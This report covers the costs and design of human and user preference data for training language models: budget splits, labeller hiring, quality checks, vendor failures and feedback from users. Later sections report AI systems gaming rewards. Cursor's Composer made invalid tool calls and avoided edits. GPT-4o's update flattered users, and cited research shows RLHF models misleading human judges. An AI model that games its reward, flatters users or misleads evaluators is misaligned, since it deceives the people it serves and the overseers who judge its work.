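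With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to put a growing share into comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. Skipping SFT entirely worked poorly, especially in mathematics, because the base model often gave an answer with no working and DPO alone did not teach it the required format. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved performance on analytical tests by 15–20%.

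Example answers and comparisons don't always cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 per example answer and $0.0011 per comparison for data from GPT-4o. For human work, they compare an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example answer with Google Cloud's price of $0.67 per comparison. Under most of the price ratios they tried, the best plan was still to do some SFT and then use a larger amount of preference data.

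The exact split between SFT and RL data may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that on most tasks, splits covering 55–75% of the possible range achieved at least 90% of the best score. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a good split can save thousands of examples, because when extra data improves performance only slightly, closing even a small gap can take many more examples.

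Splits that worked for small models usually worked for larger ones too, so the team suggests a cheap way to choose:

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it at the full budget with five different splits, putting 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% into SFT.
2. Decide how much performance to give up in exchange for flexibility. The team recommends 5–10%.
3. Find the range of splits that stay within that tolerance and use its midpoint for the large model.

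With a tolerance of 5%, this procedure found an acceptable split for the larger model in 94.3% of cases. These checks covered models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The wider experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly no more than 15,000 examples, so the method is untested at the scale of the largest laboratories. A 5% loss is also substantial. If the best split scores 80% on a mathematics test, a split that scores 76% counts as acceptable, and a laboratory might have to buy a lot of data to recover those four points.

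### Choosing which pairs to label

A reward model learns more from some pairs than others. If one answer is obviously better, the label adds little. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares several ways of choosing pairs. The best method in the paper, Swiss InfoGain, is based on Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, it estimates the probability p that one item will beat another and prioritises pairs with a high p(1 − p). This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

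In a simulation with 100 items, the tournament method Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with the Bradley–Terry formula needed more than 17,500 to do better, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer comparisons. A laboratory has little reason to expect a similar reduction, because the simulation had no language models or human labellers. It also only ranked a fixed list of items, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

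Labellers also make the most mistakes on close pairs. If focusing on these pairs raised random errors from 10% to 30%, each label would be worth only a quarter as much by the earlier formula, which could cancel out the benefit of choosing them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) identifies two properties that govern learning from a limited number of pairs: the margin between the answers and how well the comparisons connect with one another. Connections matter because knowing that A beats B and C beats D isn't enough to work out whether A beats C.

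Choosing pairs in rounds also causes delays. A laboratory can prepare random pairs in advance, but in a tournament it has to wait for each round's results before it can select the next pairs. If labellers are paid by the hour, it makes sense to use a few large rounds and mix some random pairs into each.

### When to stop buying

A laboratory can't work out from these curves how many comparisons its own project needs, but it can get a reasonable estimate from a pilot. It first chooses the quality it wants to improve and sets aside test prompts that it won't use for training. It then buys a few thousand comparisons of its current model's answers, enough to clear the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. It sends a few hundred of the pairs to two labellers to estimate random error.

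Next, the engineers train reward models on random subsets of the pilot data, for example 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons. They use each one to improve the policy and measure the result. Best-of-n is a cheap way to do this because it doesn't require training a new policy, but the laboratory should confirm the final result with the method it plans to use. Plotting quality against spending shows how much quality improved the last time the number of comparisons doubled.

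Suppose a pilot of 4,000 usable comparisons costs $9 each, or $36,000, and the win rate has been rising by two percentage points with each doubling. If that continues, the next batches look like this:

| Total after the batch | Cost of the batch | Gain in win rate | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | $36,000 | 2 points | $18,000 |
| 16,000 | $72,000 | 2 points | $36,000 |
| 32,000 | $144,000 | 2 points | $72,000 |
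| 64,000 | $288,000 | 2 points | $144,000 |

If the laboratory values a point at $50,000, it should stop at 16,000 comparisons. It can set that value by estimating what the same money would achieve if spent on, for example, more accurate labellers, more example answers or a larger reward model. It should redraw the curve after every batch, since the gain per doubling may shrink.

A win rate measured on 1,000 test comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a single two-point rise could easily be luck. The trend over several batches is more reliable, and a larger test set reduces the error.

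The curve can flatten before the laboratory has enough data. The reward model may be too small to learn more, the answers may have come from an outdated policy, or the labellers may share a bias that the test has exposed. Before it stops buying, the laboratory can train a larger reward model on its existing data, then buy one small batch of fresh answers judged by different people. If either change makes the curve rise again, buying more of the same kind of comparisons would have been a mistake.

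## Hiring labellers and checking their work

Two laboratories can spend the same amount on the same number of comparisons and end up with different models because their labellers differ in knowledge, opinions and available time. A laboratory influences all three when it chooses labellers, writes their instructions and checks their work. The usual checks are good at catching careless labellers but much worse at catching a mistake that most labellers make.

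### Whom to hire

Laboratories can find labellers most quickly on open crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where anyone who meets a laboratory's criteria can take the tasks it posts. The laboratory has to screen and train these workers itself, and it knows little about the people it pays.

A data vendor takes over recruitment and management. Workers often know the vendor by another name. Scale AI runs the platforms Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge AI runs DataAnnotation, according to Lambert's Interconnects newsletter article *Futures of the data foundry business model*. The vendor's fee can be substantial. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarises reporting by The Information. If nearly all of Mercor's direct costs are workers' pay,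 clients paid about $1.37 per dollar of that pay in 2025, which matches the earlier estimate, and about $1.49 in the second quarter of 2026.

Specialists usually come through a vendor too. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site bianet, and candidates for this kind of work first have a video interview with an AI avatar. A low acceptance rate mostly shows that many people apply, so a laboratory has to test the successful applicants on its own tasks to find out whether they judge answers accurately.

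The remaining option is to employ labellers directly, which saves the fee and keeps unreleased models inside the company. Interconnects gives Google as an example. Researchers can also do some of the labelling. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry in China and the United States, describes research groups at Chinese model developers labelling data while they wait for computing time.

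Employees are cheaper than vendors' labellers only if they have enough work. Suppose a vendor charges $75 an hour for a labeller who earns $50. An employee on the same wage costs $50 for every hour, including hours with nothing to label, so the laboratory saves money only if the employee is busy more than two thirds of the time. Taxes, benefits and management raise that threshold. Few laboratories could keep a cardiologist or a tax lawyer that busy, so specialist work tends to stay with vendors.

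### Getting a place in the queue

Vendors can organise only a limited number of good labellers at once, and Lambert says they favour large orders and customers with an influential brand or the potential for large future revenue. A well-known laboratory may get a discount on its first batches, while an unknown one may struggle to get data quickly even if it has the money. Newer vendors are an alternative because they often build their business on customers that the largest vendors turn away.

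A customer should read the contract closely. Lambert says some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and default terms often prevent a customer from releasing the results openly. The customer and vendor also need to agree on whether the data will be exclusive. A Mercor vice-president told 硅星人Pro that vendors develop some datasets with one laboratory for its use alone and deliver others to several customers.

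The two sides then write the instructions. One answer may be accurate but ignore a request for three sentences, while another keeps to three sentences but contains a small error. Unless the instructions specify which matters more, labellers will decide for themselves, and the reward model will learn a mixture of their preferences. The two sides also have to specify whether labellers may look things up, what to do when both answers are bad, and when to skip a question.

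### Six weeks of batches

In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, the vendor delivers comparisons weekly. A simple way to calibrate in the first weeks is to have the laboratory's staff and the labellers judge the same few hundred pairs, discuss their disagreements, and rewrite the instructions where unclear wording caused them.

The laboratory hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. If it spends at an even rate, it will have paid about $333,000, two thirds of the money, by the end of week four, and may not yet know whether the data is helping. A laboratory with enough bargaining power could ask for a smaller first order or the right to stop after calibration.

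Lambert's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, bought preference data on these terms. It was the team's first attempt to use human preferences, and its training methods weren't ready to turn the data into clear gains on its tests. The vendor kept to its schedule, so in the last weeks the team had to collect comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. A laboratory can reduce this risk by running its whole pipeline on public or AI-generated comparisons before it signs a contract.

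For each delivery of labels, engineers remove duplicates and broken records, check a sample by hand, and send unclear cases back with corrected instructions. They then retrain the reward model and, when enough has changed, the policy, so that labellers judge new answers in later weeks.

Engineers can also check a batch of labels with an ablation, in which they train one model with the batch and another without it, then compare the two. 硅星人Pro reports that model developers have started to calculate the return on their data purchases, run ablations and blacklist vendors whose data is messy. However, a single batch may improve a model by less than the test can detect, so finding no difference doesn't prove that the labels were bad.

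### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta's *Llama 2* report gives one of the fullest public accounts of collecting feedback in repeated rounds. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 84,388 in the seventh and 249,356 in the last. The first seven batches made up only about 20% of the total, so Meta bought most of its data after it had tried out the process. During the collection, it trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF.

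Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much. When the preference was strong, Meta trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores. Meta did not publish what it paid, but at $1.30 to $5 each, the comparisons would have cost $1.8 million to $7.1 million.

Applicants had to pass four tests, covering language skills, sensitive topics, judging answers and writing answers. To pass the judging test, they had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. This screens out people who misunderstand the task, but it also selects people who share the team's taste.

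Meta found that example answers from different platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance, which is direct evidence that the choice of supplier matters. Its evidence on the comparisons is less clear, because Meta was also changing its training methods as the chat model improved from version to version, so the improvement can't all be credited to the labels.

### What agreement measures

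Labellers often disagree about open-ended answers. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group did so about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd labellers only about 63% of the time.

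Even OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when they compared summaries in an earlier project. If all that disagreement came from random mistakes, about 16% of the labels would be wrong. But some of it comes from differences in taste. For example, one person may want a short answer about back pain, while another wants every possible cause. A vendor that promises 95% agreement on open-ended questions is probably choosing pairs that are easy to compare or training labellers to follow a simple rule.

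NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 40,000 response pairs, filtered for agreement between labellers. It covers general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks, with specialist labellers for the subjects that need them. At least three people judged each pair independently and gave short written reasons. NVIDIA kept the three judgements closest together and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

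Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model can pick the better answer. These scores were about ten points above the previous best results. NVIDIA changed the labellers, the tasks and the filtering together, so it is unclear how much the selection of labellers contributed. Filtering by agreement can also remove correct judgments. If three labellers like a confident answer and two others notice that it is false, the rule keeps the three and discards the two.

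### Shared blind spots

Labellers can overlook errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowd labellers to rate answers and mark specific faults, such as factual errors and contradictions. They prompted a model to write some answers more assertively and others less so. The crowd missed factual errors that the researchers caught in their own careful annotations, and it missed more of them when the answer was assertive. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive.

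In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming.

Labellers also bring their opinions to the work. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to about 1,500 US survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained with human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who replied to an OpenAI survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

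Instructions and example answers could also have caused that resemblance. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests the labellers' influence more directly. The team collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Keeping the disagreements in the training data reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes.

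A laboratory has to decide whose judgement it wants on each kind of question. Questions about drug interactions need labellers who know the right answer, rather than a representative sample of the public. Expertise matters less when judging how blunt an assistant should be about a user's poem, but if the labellers come from a narrow group, their idea of good manners can be mistaken for everyone's.

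### Labellers who use AI

Labellers paid by the task can save time by using a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave 44 Mechanical Turk workers a summarisation task and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. A follow-up study on Prolific estimated about 30%. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved that share. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of the Prolific participants surveyed admitted using AI to help with open-ended questions.

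All three figures concern written answers and may not apply to comparisons, where a labeller can copy a chatbot's verdict with one click and leave no text to analyse. Professional labellers also risk losing better-paid work if a vendor catches them using one. Still, Interconnects says it is increasingly hard to guarantee that a vendor's data doesn't come partly from a language model. 硅星人Pro mentions unconfirmed reports that sellers get experts to endorse synthetic data.

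If labellers get their answers from a chatbot, the laboratory pays a human price for judgements it could have bought for about a cent each, and it loses the independence it was paying for. Three labellers who put the same pair to the same chatbot will probably agree, so their work will look excellent on an agreement check. Simple attention checks don't help much either. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of them.

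### Pay, time limits and sudden changes

Working conditions can explain some careless work. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria joined a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client soon cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who went over the limit were not paid for that task. The project's workforce tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines.

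Each of these changes could damage the data. A labeller who loses pay for running over time has a reason to skip the fact-check, and one who can't get an answer about a guideline has to guess. Tripling the workforce brings in many people who missed the calibration. However, this is one anonymous worker's account, and nobody measured the accuracy of the project's labels before and after the changes.

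Other reporting describes similar pressure. Bansal (2025), in the Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, interviewed a worker who at first had 30 minutes, and later only 15, to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words. The shorter limit made her doubt the quality of her work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the campaign group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America, reports on a survey of 160 US data workers, who were not a random sample. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and about two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks.

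Halving the time labellers spend on each task can raise the total cost. At $50 an hour, cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 saves $12.50. But if hurrying raised random errors from 10% to 25%, the laboratory would need about 2.6 times as many labels for the same result, by the noise formula in the previous section. At half the price each, those labels would cost 28% more in total. These error rates are invented, but a laboratory can measure its own by giving two groups the same pairs with different time limits.

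Raising pay alone may not improve the labels. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied what they paid Mechanical Turk workers for simple tasks. Better-paid workers did more tasks, but no more accurately. The tasks were far easier than judging legal advice, where higher pay can also attract people who know the subject. The evidence that labellers' blind spots affect the model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that low pay or sudden changes do.

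Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, misclassified contractors, not paid them for time spent in queues and exposed workers to disturbing content. Surge AI faces class actions over alleged wage theft.

Clients also lose out when experienced labellers leave. Another worker, whom bianet calls Deniz, spent two years on a 30-person team for the Russian company Yandex until everyone learned by email that the project was over. If the client later wants similar data, it has to pay to recruit and calibrate labellers again.

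### When a vendor fails

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services. The code collected login credentials but was found and removed within hours. Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that it had been breached, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside investigators were looking into the breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

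How much data leaked is uncertain. Lapsus$, a separate extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes, while SANS Internet Storm Center puts it at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Unconfirmed reports said the breach may also have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims.

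Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a company spokesman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond. The pause was still in place in July, according to 茄子. Besides losing time, a laboratory in Meta's position has unjudged answers that get older, and a replacement vendor has to start calibration from the beginning.

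At least seven class actions followed within weeks. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Screenshots can help a vendor catch labellers who use AI or bill for idle time, but the vendor must then protect a store of sensitive material, some of which may show a client's unreleased model.

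Vendors can also run out of work or money. Sama, a data vendor with a large office in Nairobi, announced 1,108 redundancies there after Meta ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Seven months later it was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Mercor is growing quickly, but model developers provide about 91% of its revenue, so it too depends on a few customers' plans.

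Hiring a second vendor makes a laboratory less dependent on the first. If the second vendor takes a fifth of a $500,000 order and the laboratory discards a quarter of that vendor's work during calibration, the added cost is about $25,000 plus staff time. Two vendors offer less protection if they rely on the same software or recruit the same people. The laboratory should also keep its own copies of the instructions, the test items and every delivered label, and give vendors no more information about a model than labellers need.

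### What the checks cost

A laboratory can check labels in several ways, most of which cost little compared with the labels. The table uses illustrative proportions and an assumed 100,000 comparisons at $5 each.

| Check | Amount | Total cost | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items with known answers | 5% extra pairs | $25,000 | $0.25 |
| Overlapping labels | Second label on 5% of pairs | $25,000 | $0.25 |
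| Expert audit | 2% of pairs, at $10 each | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| Bonus for accuracy | 10% of the price on average | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Total | | $120,000 | $1.20 |

In the earlier example, a laboratory with $1 of overhead per comparison kept two thirds of its data and paid $9 per usable judgement. If these checks raised the share kept to five sixths, the cost would fall to $8.64, and the labels should also be more accurate. If the share stayed at two thirds, the cost would rise to $10.80.

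Test items are pairs whose correct answer the laboratory already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Each labeller needs enough of them to limit the effect of luck. If the pass mark is 80% and each labeller gets 20 test items, about 4% of labellers who are right 90% of the time would fail, and 24% of those who are right 70% of the time would pass. With 50 items, these figures fall to about 1% and 8%. Experts have to write the items and replace them as labellers start to recognise them or share the answers.

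The choice of test items determines which mistakes they catch. If every item pairs a good answer with an obviously bad one, the test will catch only people who click at random. Some items should pair a confident, well-written false answer with a plain correct one. Hosking and colleagues found that labellers tend to miss factual errors in confident answers. Such items are among the few cheap ways to detect this, because the laboratory compares labellers' choices with the facts rather than with one another's choices.

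Overlapping labels show how often and where labellers disagree. When disagreements cluster on one kind of question, the instructions are probably unclear there, so rewording them may help more than replacing labellers. In an audit, an expert with more time and access to sources judges a sample again. At $100 an hour, the $10 in the table buys six minutes, which is enough time to check a recipe but not a contract. An audit of specialist work can cost as much as the original label, so it makes sense to concentrate on answers where a mistake could hurt someone.

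Bonuses can work when extra effort improves the result. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that people proofread better when they could earn a bonus for the errors they caught. A bonus for agreeing with other labellers is riskier because it rewards guessing what the majority will choose, and a labeller who sees that the popular answer is wrong would lose the bonus by giving the right one. A laboratory can avoid this by basing the bonus on accuracy in test items and audited answers, and by paying for time spent checking facts.

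## Learning from a product's own users

A product's users judge answers to their own questions without being paid. But most users leave no reaction, and those who react may be rewarding a friendly tone rather than a correct answer.

### From hearts to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that users left on messages from its chatbot, Meta AI. Users leave a heart by holding down a message and choosing the emoji, which they do for only about 0.1% of messages.

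Meta also considered thumbs up and thumbs down. It chose hearts because they were clearly positive, there were enough of them, and they were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs up. A new user counted as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. However, people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes users stay.

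The training went as follows:

1. The team labelled each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and kept up to ten turns of the conversation as context.
2. It built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate, a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart".
3. It trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. If the reward model predicts a 20% chance, the penalty is 1.61 when the user did leave a heart and 0.22 when the user didn't.
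4. It combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which it had trained on annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.
5. The policy, with 70 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each prompt. The team trained it towards the answer with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

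Training one version took 256 H100 graphics processors one to two days. At the $2.50 per processor-hour that Sarr assumed, that would cost about $15,000 to $31,000.

A label of 0 provides little information, because most people never leave hearts even when they are happy with an answer. The labels also come from separate conversations, whereas a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward model could therefore learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which answers are good. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public set of comparisons, so that each answer had only a "good" or "bad" label. A reward model trained on the separated answers was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

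Given one message with a heart and one without, the finished reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to correct this.

### Meta's live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least one million prompts.

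| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the most heart-driven one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between helpfulness scores are meaningful. The most heart-driven version's score dropped by 0.25, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that a labeller would prefer its answer to the original's about 44% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. For the middle version, the figure is about 48%. This conversion from average scores is rough, but it suggests a small loss at the lower weight and a noticeable one at the higher weight.

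Responses changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The two heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The policy learned to end conversations, and in some chats the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept writing.

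The 9.7% and 28% gains are small in absolute terms. In a million messages, the original version would collect about 1,000 hearts, the middle version 1,097 and the most heart-driven version 1,280. Han and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.034 for the 9.7% rise, which means that chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3.4% of the time. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to versions, and a user who sends several prompts may leave several hearts. If everyone who left a heart left two, the variance would double and the p-value would rise to about 0.13, which is weak evidence. The 28% rise would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

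### How much traffic this takes

At one heart per 1,000 messages, the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set require about 100 million messages. A product that handles a million messages a day would take 100 days to collect them, and one that handles 10,000 a day would take 27 years. More generally:

messages needed = signals wanted / (reaction rate × share the laboratory can use)

If privacy settings and spam ruled out half the hearts, the laboratory would need 200 million messages. Meta didn't test fewer than 100,000 hearts, so a smaller set might also work. If collection is slow, the early hearts may be out of date by the time the laboratory trains on them.

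Live tests also need traffic. The table shows how many messages each version must answer to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hearts from a starting rate of 0.1%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True rise in hearts | Messages per version |
|---|---|
| 28% | 230,000 |
| 10% | 1.7 million |
| 5% | 6.4 million |
| 2% | 40 million |

These figures also assume that messages are independent, so a real test would need more of them. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times the traffic, and most updates to a mature product bring small improvements.

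A more frequent signal needs far less traffic. Every chat response can be labelled by whether the user replies within ten minutes, and every edit by a coding assistant can be labelled by whether it stays in the program. If a laboratory can label half of all edits, it needs only 200,000 edits to get 100,000 labels. A small company with a specialised product may therefore learn more from its users than its size suggests, if the product naturally records what people did with the answers.

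### Reactions as a way of sorting answers

Another team at Meta decided against training directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* covers AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, leave a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs up mostly agreed with a reward model trained on labellers' preferences.

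The team still judged these signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so the reward model scored long answers higher than useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Some types of chat, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions, so the reward model could score the type of chat instead of the quality of the reply. It also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns.

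The team kept trained labellers' judgements as its main reward and used the predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers for SFT. This limits the damage from a bad prediction, because an overrated answer adds only one poor example to the training set. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing more of whatever the reward model overrates.

Users' prompts can be valuable even if users give no feedback on the responses. The team trained two copies of the same model on different sets of prompts, one from conversations with its latest model and the other from conversations with earlier ones. In an A/B test, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the model trained on the newer prompts. A laboratory can take recent questions from its users, which reflect what they want to ask, and pay labellers to spend time reading and comparing the answers.

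### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster system at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version of its coding model, Composer. It turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

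This speed keeps the data on-policy, and users typically respond within an hour of an edit. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The figures are still more informative than a rise in hearts, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run it.

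Cursor's Composer model learned ways to game its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question scores 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, so asking a question scores better even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

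Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to catch in live use, because real people complain when a model stops doing its job. This is plausible for code, where failures tend to be obvious. Complaints offer less protection when the hack is telling users what they want to hear.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory about the user, and a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

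Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each model said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI chose to follow its users' reactions over its testers' impressions.

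The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test could not independently check the thumbs reward, because thumbs were also one of its measures. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the test. Judging Meta's heart-trained model by its hearts would have the same problem, but Meta also tracked helpfulness and could see it fall.

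OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B test results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

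OpenAI's account is the best-known evidence that training on user approval can make a model sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the cause because the company changed several things at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Nobody outside the company has been able to retrain the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the sycophancy disappears.

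### Why people approve of bad advice

Controlled experiments support part of OpenAI's explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one about a personal conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses as higher quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

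A laboratory that collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from those conversations would have trained its model to give the worse advice. Retention would have been misleading too, since people said they wanted to come back. Meta's finding that heart reactions correlate with retention therefore can't show that they measure good answers.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines chats with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Among the conversations that users rated, those with such signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. When the risk was to beliefs, it most often came from Claude agreeing too readily with what the user already thought.

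Some users in that study sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and regretted it soon afterwards. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded success. Other users acted on false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and most of them never discovered the mistake. Waiting longer for a reaction would therefore help with the first group but not with the second.

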